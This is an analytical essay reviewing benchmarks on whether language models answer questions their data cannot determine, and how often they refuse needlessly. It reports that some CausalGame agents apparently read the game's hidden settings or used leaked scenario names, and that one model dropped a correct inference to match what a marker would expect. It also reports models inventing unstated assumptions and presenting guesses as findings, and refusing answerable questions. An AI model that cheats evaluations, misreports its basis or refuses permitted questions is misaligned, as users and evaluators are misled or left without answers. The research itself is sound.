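Astra didn't need a long investigation either, since its median attempt used a single command. Across all the models on the hard exam, answering a non-identifiable question took a median of 116,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for correctly declining one. On the first exam the two medians were about equal. The hard-exam difference is hard to reconcile with the view that models take the easiest acceptable response. The models that answered had missed the problem, so they ran a whole analysis of a quantity that the data couldn't determine.

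Leban and colleagues read the traces of eight leading models to find where each one first committed to a method. Among the answers that graders could mark as simply right or wrong, 61% of the wrong ones already contained the error at that first commitment.

### A hidden cause and a familiar method

Models answered a non-identifiable question 796 times across both exams. In 502 of these cases the main story contained an instrument, and in another 243 a larger story contained something like an instrument. By contrast, when a hidden cause came with two recorded variables that gave only indirect evidence about it, ten of the twelve models declined more than 92% of the time on the hard exam.

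So most models can recognise that an unrecorded cause is a problem, but they go wrong when a well-known method seems to solve it. For the irrigation question, Qwen 3.6 35B checked the standard conditions for a valid instrument, found that they all held, and concluded that the effect was identifiable. It did not check which fields the estimate would describe.

Models also made the opposite error. A hidden common cause doesn't always prevent an answer. In a textbook example, an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect tar except through smoking, an analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, then combine the two estimates. Causal researchers call this the *front-door* method.

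Many of the false declines came on questions of this kind. On one of them, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA declined in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave a number. The models that declined seem to have found the hidden cause without checking whether the answer could still be determined. We'd expect this if they were reacting to a suspicious feature of the story instead of completing the check.

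A small follow-up experiment gives similar evidence. The researchers wrote four stories for each of ten problems, keeping the data and the causal structure the same. On one front-door problem, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B both declined to answer for the same two stories and tried to answer for the other two. On a non-identifiable problem, Qwen declined for three stories but answered for one about rainfall, apparently because that story described two ways of measuring the hidden variable. On most of the other problems, changing the story made little or no difference, so wording seems to matter mainly when the inference is difficult.

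### Which assumptions are allowed?

Some wrong answers are less clearly wrong than others. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly reasoned that the subsidy could identify the average effect if the variables added together, so that irrigation did the same damage on every field. If irrigation adds 2 tons to permeable fields and has the same effect everywhere, the average effect is 2 tons.

Economists often make assumptions of this kind, but the benchmark gives no credit for them. It also gives no credit for a range of possible effects, although a range would be the most useful answer to some of these questions. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures whether an agent adopts their standard of identifiability.

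But Opus wrongly said that the story described the variables as adding together, and the irrigation question included no data for checking this claim. An analyst's answer of "2 tons, if irrigation affects all fields equally" would be defensible, but when a model invents that assumption and reports the effect as identified, the user can't tell that the answer depends on it.

### Learning only from survivors

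The irrigation table is missing a column, but missing cases create a different problem. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns that problem into a game in which an agent designs a drone by deciding how heavily to protect each of seven parts. The agent can study damage records from past missions, but only for drones that came back. Depending on the set-up, it then either submits a design immediately or first tests its ideas on up to 200 drones. Its score is the share of 1,000 drones that survive with the chosen design.

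In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones whose antennas break in bad weather are therefore more likely to survive, so broken antennas are overrepresented in the records. An agent that ignores the missing drones will conclude that the antenna should be strengthened, which would make the drones easier to find.

The best of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. When the researchers replaced the survivors' records with a balanced sample, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% among agents that could run tests and from 65.4% to 72.6% among those that couldn't.

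That rise of 7 to 9 points is probably an upper limit on how much ignoring selection hurts performance. A balanced sample contains more useful information, so even an agent that reasoned perfectly might do better with one if it had few or no tests. The game also doesn't measure whether agents would decline, since every agent has to submit a design.

It does show that access to more data isn't always enough. Selection still hurt agents that could run tests to learn about drones that didn't come back, an option nobody with the clinic's table has. In 9.7% of the antenna sessions that Chen and colleagues examined, the agent found a suitably weak antenna during testing and then submitted a stronger one. Only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in their written reports.

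### Knowing the name of a bias

One objection is that models can already explain this kind of error. Any of them can define survivorship bias, and most could probably describe how the statistician Abraham Wald advised the American military on bomber armour during the Second World War by considering the planes that hadn't returned. It therefore seems odd to say that models lack the inference.

A model can know about a bias and still fail to tell when it applies. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older models, including GPT-4o, on CausalPitfalls, a benchmark covering 15 common problems in causal analysis. One is *Simpson's paradox*, a well-known statistical trap in which a trend across a whole population reverses within each subgroup. In one example, models had to judge whether real data on research grants in the Netherlands revealed a bias in favour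 of men. Every model tested got it wrong, either by blaming gender bias or by bringing up Simpson's paradox, although a careful analysis supports neither explanation.

In another example, models had to judge from data whether a drink was good for health. The researchers varied the drink's name and its true effect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial whenever it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful whenever it was named "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time.

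CausalPitfalls also has a good design for separating ability from unprompted use. One of its 15 problems is *Berkson's paradox*, a form of selection bias. For example, two unrelated illnesses can seem related among hospital patients because either one can put someone in hospital. Du and colleagues ask about each problem in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the variable to adjust for, and the hardest just asks whether a treatment affects an outcome. A model that succeeds only with hints has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted. The main results average the five versions, which hides this comparison.

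### Ability or unprompted use?

The best evidence that recent models can often make this inference comes from CausalDS. Kimi K2.6 reasoned that the irrigation subsidy might reveal only the effect on fields that responded to it. It then guessed that the question came from a course or dataset with a simpler expected answer, remarked that "the problem might not be that nuanced", and gave the wrong answer. It had made the inference but discarded it to give the answer it thought a marker would expect, which fits the scoring view better than this one.

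Repeated runs give similar evidence. The first exam has five non-identifiable questions about whether or how the data identify an effect. Qwen 3.6 35B declined each of them in at least one of its three runs, but declined only one in all three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined four at least once and none every time. A model that could not make the inference at all would produce this pattern only by guessing. So few questions can't rule out guessing, but unreliable reasoning seems more likely.

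Asking about identification directly also helped some models. On the same exam, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 87% of the time when asked about identification, but only 11% of the time when asked to estimate the effect. On the hard exam, the figures were 88% and 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar drop on both exams. It looks like these models can do the check but don't do it on their own when asked for a number.

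DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and K2-MoVA complicate that reading because they did the reverse, declining more often when asked for an estimate. Differences in the questions' wording complicate it too. At least one version of the identification question included an instruction not to assume that an effect is the same for everyone, which rules out the argument Opus used for irrigation. The question asking for an estimate of the average effect had no such instruction.

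CausalGame also gave agents hints in early runs, when the software accidentally exposed the names of the scenarios. One agent found a name containing the words "trap" and "shift" and correctly inferred that conditions would change before the final test. In trials where agents repeated a leaked name in their reports, average survival was 18.5 points higher than in trials after the researchers fixed the leak.

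A short hint may therefore lead a model to reason in a way it wouldn't by itself, as Enke's reminders did for people. But GLM-5.1's survival rate with leaked names was 94%, well above the 78% to 85% that the designers had calculated as the best possible. Some agents had also found ways to read the game's hidden settings, so part of the improvement may have come from cheating.

The evidence fits a weaker version of this view better. Most recent models seem able to make the inference sometimes, at least when the input mentions the missing variable, but they don't reliably make it or follow it through to the last step. Tables like the clinic's are harder because the model must also think of the missing cases itself, which CausalDS doesn't test.

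A good test would give models pairs of tables that look complete but have missing cases. The missing cases would leave the answer open in one table and make no difference in the other. Some models would also get a reminder to consider how the cases entered the data. If models can make this inference but don't do so unprompted, the reminder should make them decline more often on the first kind of table but not on the second. If they lack the ability, the reminder would either have no effect or make them start declining both.

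## The view that answering is often the better response

People constantly answer questions without complete information, and they are usually right to. Someone who is asked whether a shop opens on Sundays says yes without first checking whether a burst pipe has closed it. The explanations so far treat this behavior as a mistake when models do it. On this view, a model that fills a gap with a sensible assumption is often giving users what they want, and needless refusals deserve more attention.

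### What a question implies

People who ask a question normally believe that it has an answer. In *Judgement in a Social Context*, Schwarz (1993) applies this point to surveys, using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners expect a speaker to be clear, relevant and truthful, and to tell them as much as they need to know. That would explain why respondents who are asked about a fictitious bill guess at its meaning instead of doubting that it exists. In ordinary conversation they could ask what the speaker meant, but a well-trained interviewer may only reply, "Whatever it means to you."

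Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991), in *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research*, tested this idea by asking German university students for their attitude to an "educational contribution", a policy the researchers had made up. Just beforehand, some students had estimated the average tuition fees at American universities, while others had estimated how much the Swedish government pays each student in support. The students asked about Sweden were more favourable to the contribution. When the researchers then asked what the contribution was, the students' definitions drew on the estimation question they had answered.

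The policy was imaginary, but the answers weren't careless. The students used the best evidence they had about what the researchers meant.

People also infer meaning from a question's format. Schwarz describes a survey in which German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the six lowest points. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did, because a negative number suggested failure rather than just a lack of success.

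A tidy table could work in the same way. A manager who hands over 400 complete rows and asks what share of patients benefited seems to vouch that the rows are enough. The manager may also want only the share among those who replied, in which case 80% is correct.

How strongly a question suggests that the data can answer it depends on what the asker knows. In experiments that Schwarz reviews, leading questions about an accident distorted people's memories when a researcher asked them, but not when people thought the questions came from a lawyer for one side. In another study, the effect disappeared when the questioner seemed not to know what had happened. People who upload a table often don't know how it was compiled, so their question is weak evidence that the table can answer it.

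Grice's rules, including the one against saying things without adequate evidence, also apply to whoever replies. A user who asks about all 1,000 patients and is told only "80%" will reasonably assume that the evidence covers all of them.

### What a "don't know" conceals

Another argument for answering is that people who decline may know more than they reveal. Political scientists have debated this for years because surveys often measure political knowledge by counting correct answers to factual questions. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, Jeffery Mondak objected to treating a wrong answer and a "don't know" as the same absence of knowledge. The count partly measures willingness to guess, so two people who half-remember the same facts can get different scores. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without a "don't know" option.

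Miller and Orr (2008), in *Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation*, found that estimates of political knowledge were higher without a "don't know" option. But lucky guesses alone would produce an increase. Suppose 100 people face a question with four possible answers, and 40 get it right, 20 get it wrong and 40 say they don't know. If those last 40 have to choose and know nothing at all, about ten will pick the right answer, and the share of correct answers will rise from 40% to about 50% even though nobody knows more.

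To separate luck from knowledge, researchers can ask people who declined to answer for their best guess and compare the results with chance. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007) did this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* and found little sign of partial knowledge, because the guesses were statistically no better than chance.

Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 paper, discussed in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011). They found that discouraging "don't know" produced many more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites both studies, among others, and puts the share of people who know a fact but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3%. A later statistical analysis, *"Don't Know" Responses,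 Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015), also rejected the claim that these responses hide a good deal of knowledge.

Declining can even give researchers information that forced answers would hide. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 survey questions and found that when more people said "don't know" to a question, those who did answer it tended to be less confident. The share of "don't know" responses explained about half the variation in the other respondents' confidence.

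The hidden-knowledge argument is weak for people but somewhat stronger for models. On the logic problems with an added "Unknown" option, models could apparently have solved about one in seven of those they declined. In the video test, most open models' unsupported picks matched the true order more often than chance would predict. A guess that is right 70% of the time has some value to a user who knows it is a guess.

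### Putting a price on refusing

Whether to guess also depends on how much harm errors and refusals do. The usual scoring argument penalizes only errors, but *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes needless refusals. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable, and the other half come from AbstentionBench, where the right response is to decline. Correct answers and warranted refusals each earn 1 point. A needless refusal loses 2 points, on the grounds that the user still needs the information and has to get it from someone else.

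A wrong answer does more harm on some questions than on others. The researchers had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm, then turned these choices into penalties. The median penalty is 2 points, the average is about 5 and the highest is about 105. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 postgraduate students.

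If a question is answerable, a wrong answer costs *L* and a needless refusal costs *C*, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed if refusing is free | Confidence needed if a needless refusal costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 15 | 94% | 81% |
| 105 | 99% | 97% |

On the median question, a model that knows the question is answerable should always try, because a refusal would lose as much as the worst possible answer.

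In practice, a model can't be sure that a question is answerable. For a question with a penalty of 2, an answer that is right with probability *P* has an expected score of 3*P* − 2. If the question has probability *u* of being unanswerable, refusing has an expected score of 3*u* − 2. The model should therefore answer whenever *P* is greater than *u*. This rule favors answering, and it works badly for invisible gaps because a model that hasn't noticed the gap will estimate *u* as close to zero.

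Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model was prompted to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly but scored well below it overall. The published rates can be used to calculate how often each model was wrong and how often it refused needlessly.

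| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| Answerable questions: needlessly declined | 22.7% | 2.7% |
| Unanswerable questions: declined | 91.9% | 62.4% |
| Overall score | 0.823 | 0.730 |

Gemini was sometimes too cautious. One question described a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade, calling each a cocktail, and asked what kind of alcoholic drink they had in common. Gemini replied that it could not answer. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1.07 points, so even a wrong answer would have been better than refusing.

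The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Half of the benchmark's questions should be refused, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If every error lost the average of 5.1 points, Sol would score higher per question than Gemini when fewer than about 9% of the questions were unanswerable. The calculation is rough because errors vary in severity, but it shows how a model that answers more often could serve most users better and still score lower on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions.

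The penalty for refusing also affects how models rank. When Lei and colleagues varied it from 0 to 64, the ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upward, where models that answer more readily, such as Sol, moved up.

Models don't seem to weigh these costs well by themselves. The four models tested without added instructions answered more than 70% of all questions, although only half were answerable. Telling them to consider the consequences of an error before answering had inconsistent effects. In a similar test of four models, extended reasoning raised the share of answerable questions they got right by 7 to 18 points, but it also made all four decline fewer of the unanswerable ones.

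### When the missing value can't matter

Sometimes answering requires no trade-off, because the answer is the same whatever the missing value turns out to be. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this in 16 scoring systems that doctors use to make decisions. One is the Apgar score for newborns, which gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs. A total of 7 or more is normal.

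In one case, the notes describe a baby who is pink all over (2 points), has a heart rate of 110 (2), cries vigorously (2) and breathes irregularly (1). They don't mention muscle tone. The known signs add up to 7 and muscle tone can add 0 to 2 points, so the total is between 7 and 9, which is normal. GPT-5.2 gave the four signs the same points but didn't work out the possible range. It chose "Unable to determine" on the grounds that the total required muscle tone.

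If the notes had also left out breathing, the known signs would total 6 and the range would be 6 to 10. That range crosses the threshold, so declining would be correct. In general, a model should work out the lowest and highest possible totals and answer if both fall on the same side of the threshold.

The same rule applies to the clinic's table. The share of all patients who benefited lies between 32% and 92%. If a manager asks whether at least 30% benefited, the answer is yes, even though 600 patients never replied. But the manager can't tell from the table whether most patients benefited. A model that declined both questions because of the missing replies would be wrong to decline the first.

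Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models that newer ones have since replaced, and only on scoring systems that each model could explain correctly. The table shows how often five of them gave the right response when asked to reason step by step, and how often they did so with an added warning to avoid mistakes at all costs. (The warning claimed that the user would go to prison if the model got things wrong.)

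| Model | Settled despite the gap | Same, with warning | Not settled | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 89% | 36% | 43% |

False declines did occur, and the warning made them more common in some models. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless refusals. But in their own results, Gemini 3 Pro improved on the unsettled cases without getting worse on the settled ones, though each figure rests on only 21 to 30 cases.

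But premature answers were the bigger problem. Of 125 errors in the step-by-step runs, 102 came from filling in a plausible value for something the notes left out. Only 18 came from treating the incomplete notes as a reason to decline or choose the more serious verdict.

Some of those 102 errors are open to dispute. In one case, a patient had an inflamed pancreas, which the scoring system counts as severe if at least three of eight criteria are met. Four were normal and four were missing. Gemini 3 Pro answered that the illness wasn't severe, reasoning that three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal. If each missing result had an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, that answer would be right about 97% of the time, but at 50% each, this falls to about 69%. In a very sick patient, the results probably also worsen together. "Probably not severe, but check these four" would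 have been a good reply, whereas "Not met" presents a guess as a finding.

### Filling in the gap many times

Statisticians have an accepted method for answering questions despite missing data, called *multiple imputation*. An analyst fills in the missing values and calculates the result several times, using a different plausible set of values each time. If the results vary widely, they depend heavily on the missing data.

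van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, proposes judging language models by this standard. A model that answers from incomplete material is in effect filling in the rest, so if someone asks it the same question repeatedly, its answers should spread out as the material shrinks.

To test this, van Buuren took 400 passages from a reading test, each with one question, and cut them off at different points. A small older model, GPT-4o mini, answered each question ten times at each length. For example, when asked for the theme of the 50th Super Bowl, it always answered "golden anniversary" with the full passage, but gave several themes without it, including "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions".

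The study measured the spread of replies in two ways. *Confidence* was the share that gave the most common answer. *Entropy* took every answer into account and was higher when replies were scattered over many answers. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% as the text disappeared, but confidence fell only to 52%. Entropy rose as accuracy fell, which the proposal requires.

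That result is weaker than it sounds, because van Buuren selected the subset partly for high entropy without the passage. Entropy also tracked accuracy only loosely in the full sample. With half of each passage removed, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, and confidence explained 19%.

The most worrying cases were the 41 questions, about 10% of the total, where the model gave a consistent wrong answer without the passage. Asked what "AFC" stood for, it kept naming Asian football's governing body instead of the American Football Conference. Entropy was close to zero, so repeating the question did not reveal the error.

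The clinic's short table would probably produce the same false agreement, because a model that divides 320 by 400 will get 80% every time. Even proper multiple imputation could mislead. If an analyst filled in the 600 missing replies by assuming that silent patients benefited at about the same rate as the others, the completed tables would all give results within a few points of 80%, although the real range is 60 points wide. To reflect that range, the analyst would have to vary the assumption about silent patients as well as the individual replies.

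### What users prefer

Users don't like refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with responses from an AI system. Some responses were true and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated true answers highest, false answers about three quarters of a point lower, and refusals lowest. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

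Giving a brief reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. However, refusals didn't significantly change their overall opinion of the system.

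This is only modest support for answering. The researchers chose questions with known answers, so participants never saw a model decline a question that couldn't be answered from the evidence. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what helps people. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences could teach it to guess.

### Stating the assumption

The main objection to answering through a gap is that readers can't correct an assumption they can't see. One unanswerable question in UtilityBench is about the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble. GPT-5.6 Sol answered only "Propranolol". Propranolol is commonly used for essential tremor, the most likely diagnosis, but it can be dangerous for people with asthma, and the question doesn't include a diagnosis or her medical history. With a few more words, "Propranolol, if this is essential tremor and she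 doesn't have asthma", a doctor would know what to check.

Neither benchmark left room for such a reply. Lei and colleagues' standard prompt told models to answer or to write exactly "I cannot answer", and Watanabe and colleagues offered three fixed verdicts. Outside a test, a model asked what share of the clinic's 1,000 patients benefited could write:

> Of the 400 patients who replied, 320 (80%) said the treatment helped. If the 600 who didn't reply benefited at the same rate, the figure for all 1,000 is also 80%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

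This gives the manager the number they probably wanted and identifies the assumption behind it. Someone who knows that the clinic's unhappiest patients rarely return forms can then reject the 80%, which they couldn't do if the model had reported it alone.

If the model knows what the figure is for, it can be even more helpful. Suppose the clinic will keep offering the treatment only if at least half of all patients benefit, which requires that at least 30% of the silent patients did. The manager then only needs to know whether their rate is likely to be at least 30%, given that the rate among those who replied was 80%.

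The clinic could also find out by phoning a random 60 of the silent patients. If all 60 answered and 30 of them had benefited, the estimate for all 1,000 patients would be 62%, give or take about 8 points.

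## Do models notice the gaps they answer through?

A model that answers through a gap may have noticed the gap and answered anyway, or it may never have noticed. The explanations differ on which is more common. If scoring or habit is responsible, models should often detect the gap and then answer because training rewarded answers. If models answer because answering is often the better response, they should also notice the gap, since a model can't choose a sensible assumption without registering that it needs one. If models instead fail to make the inference that would reveal the gap, they should show no sign of having detected it. Satisficing fits either result, because a model could stop before looking for a gap or find one and take the easier route.

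To find out whether models notice gaps, researchers have examined the reasoning that models write before answering, their replies when someone interrupts that reasoning, and the numbers they compute internally. Researchers have often found signs that models notice, but mostly for gaps that a careful reader could spot from the text.

### Doubts in written reasoning

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models maths problems that lacked a necessary fact. For the largest set, they deleted one number from each of 582 school problems. In another set, models had to find quantities such as ln(*a* + *b*) without being given *a* or *b*.

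DeepSeek-R1 declined only 16.5% of the problems with a deleted number. Yet 95.5% of its responses expressed doubt about whether the problem could be solved, according to a language model that checked the reasoning step by step. On average, the first doubt came at the second of about 54 steps. Even if every response that declined expressed doubt, about 95% of the others did too. Three other reasoning models expressed doubt in 83% to 100% of their responses.

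However, a passing doubt isn't a firm conclusion, and these rates cover only incomplete problems, so they don't show how often R1 would doubt a complete one. Counts of hedging words allow a partial comparison. R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per incomplete problem and 4 times per complete one. Its responses to incomplete problems were longer, but it still used these words about four times as often per step. R1 was clearly reacting to the missing number, though some of that reaction may have been confusion.

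*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test of whether a model's reasoning recognised that information was missing. After training on problems with missing premises, a Qwen3 model recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%, and a DeepSeek model recognised it in 64.7% but declined in only 52.7%.

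So both models sometimes noticed a gap and answered anyway. But if we assume they declined only when they recognised the gap, the Qwen3 model overlooked it in 22.2% of cases and recognised it but did not decline in 14.2%. Overlooked gaps therefore accounted for about 60% of its remaining failures, and about 75% of the DeepSeek model's.

A model's habit of continuing to answer after a doubt seems easy to pass on to another model through training. Fan and colleagues trained a smaller model on just 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer responses to school problems and declined fewer of the incomplete ones.

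### Interrupting the reasoning

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on harder maths problems altered to have no answer. Some alterations deleted a key fact, while others made it ambiguous or removed the question itself. The researchers told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information.

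The models sometimes declined correctly and sometimes invented the missing information. One, for example, assumed a $9.99 handling charge and calculated a saving from it. In the remaining cases, which Liu and colleagues call *cognitive fixation*, the model repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. One model, given an undefined operation written ⊗, repeatedly considered that the problem might lack information but never stopped.

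The researchers then paused the reasoning at various points, such as each time a model wrote "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The model could correctly decline in more than half of the cases of cognitive fixation and in a fair number of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

This is weaker evidence of noticing than it seems. A long response has many stopping points, and if one correct decline is enough to count, a model that declined at random at each one with 10% probability would succeed at least once in 65% of responses with ten stopping points. Asking why a problem is unanswerable also reveals to the model that it is unanswerable.

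### What a probe can show

Researchers can avoid leading questions by examining the model's internal activity directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "unanswerable" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the probe's weights using questions already labeled answerable or unanswerable, without changing the model, then test the probe on new questions.

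Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the models reasoned, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. But by then a model may have written that something was missing, and the probe may just be detecting those words.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (a paper on text models, not the vision-language study of the same name) avoids this problem by using the model's hidden state from before it starts writing. It measures success by the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, probes on six recent open models averaged 0.94 to 0.98.

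A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that identified the type of reasoning in a task with 100% accuracy, but only because each type came in its own format. Similarly, *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports that a classifier based only on word use scored 0.94 on questions that nobody can answer. On the maths problems, that classifier did far worse than the probe, so vocabulary can't explain the maths result.

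Even a real signal may not affect the model's reply. A statistician could probably work out the season from a café's receipts, but the café's staff don't use them to tell the season. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to check, which is to remove the information from the hidden state and see whether the model's performance changes.

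Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, ran a test of this kind with questions about a passage of text. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, which gave them a *direction*, a pattern that separates the two groups. Adding it made models decline in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage didn't contain the answer.

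That direction clearly affects behaviour, but it may represent the decision to decline rather than recognition of the gap. Lavi and colleagues chose it from many candidates because it did the most to make models reply "unanswerable". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that some signal must separate refusals from made-up answers, since the model itself produces one or the other. A better test of noticing is whether a probe can still detect the gap in questions that the model went on to answer.

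### Using a probe to prompt a decline

Liu and colleagues also used their probes to intervene. When a probe's estimate that a problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, the system added a warning to the model's reasoning that information might be missing, with instructions to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if any were needed. The system could also end the reasoning early. The table shows percentages before and after the intervention for three of the five models.

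| Model | Declined | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion | Answerable problems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 55.3 → 23.4 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 53.9 → 11.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 36.3 → 12.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |

Declines rose sharply, and performance on the answerable problems fell little. But most of the increase came from cases where the model would otherwise have reached no conclusion. For the Llama model, declines rose by 44 points, while invented answers fell by only 12. The rise in declines therefore overstates how much the intervention stopped models from answering through gaps.

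The added instruction also mentioned that information might be missing, so a later decline doesn't prove that the model had already noticed. But the probe helped time the intervention. Qwen-7B declined 73.9% of the unanswerable problems when the researchers used the probe, but only 41.6% when they instead waited for the model to reply "I don't know" at a pause.

A probe may be less useful on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested a system that declined whenever a probe trained on other datasets gave a high enough score. This raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 points, but a one-line instruction about declining raised it by 5 to 9 points more.

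### Videos with the outcome missing

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, compared different kinds of gap using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. Each pair had an answerable version and an unanswerable one. In 202 of the unanswerable versions, a wall hid the outcome. In 500, the video stopped before the outcome was clear, for example while dice were still tumbling. The other 702 kept the full video but came with a question it couldn't settle, such as one about a ball of a colour that didn't appear.

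A wall is a visible gap, whereas a cut video is closer to an invisible one because every frame looks normal. A viewer can still tell, though, that the dice haven't landed.

When the prompt didn't mention declining, 16 models declined between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable versions. The range rose to between 34% and 86%, as the format view predicts, when the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

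The researchers then trained probes on three open models and tested them only on videos the model had wrongly answered and their answerable partners. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on wall videos scored 0.76 on cut ones, and a probe trained on cut videos scored 0.87 on wall ones. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results.

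The probes must have detected more than visual differences between the videos, such as whether the outcome was on screen, because probes trained on unsuitable questions about full videos also scored 0.64 to 0.88 on the wall and cut videos.

Pramono and colleagues also added a direction to the hidden state to test whether the signal could change replies. In Qwen, this raised false declines on answerable videos from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt, and from 11% to 54% under the prompt that permitted declining. The signal seems to make Qwen decline only when the prompt allows it. The prompt mattered less in Gemma 4 E4B and hardly at all in LLaVA-Video-7B.

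The effect also depended on which scenes the direction came from. Directions from the wall scenes raised Qwen's declines on other scenes from 11% to 75%, but those from the cut-video scenes raised them only to 15%. On other cut videos, a cut-video direction raised declines to 70%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the lack of evidence obvious, whereas a cut leaves the scene looking intact. If so, Qwen has a fairly general signal for visible gaps and a narrower one for less visible gaps. The difference between wall and cut-video directions was similar in Gemma but small in LLaVA.

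Only 17% to 24% of the reasoning that led to unsupported answers here expressed doubt, compared with about 95% of R1's failures on maths problems with a deleted number. The models, judges and subject matter all differ, so the gap's visibility may not be the cause. Still, results from short maths problems are not enough to show that models usually notice the gaps they answer through.

### Which gaps the evidence covers

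The table arranges the evidence roughly from the easiest gaps to spot to the hardest.

| What is missing | How a reader could spot it | Signs that models notice |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a symbol, as in ln(*a* + *b*) | At a glance | Written doubts in every response from four models |
| A number in a short maths problem | By checking what the calculation needs | Written doubts in most responses; accurate probes on similar problems |
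| The answer to a question about a passage | By searching the passage | Accurate probes; changing the signal changes the reply |
| An outcome behind a wall | By seeing the wall | Probes and a fairly general direction |
| The end of a video | By noticing that the action hasn't finished | Probes and a narrower direction |
| Cases left out by selection | By asking how the data came to be | No internal evidence |

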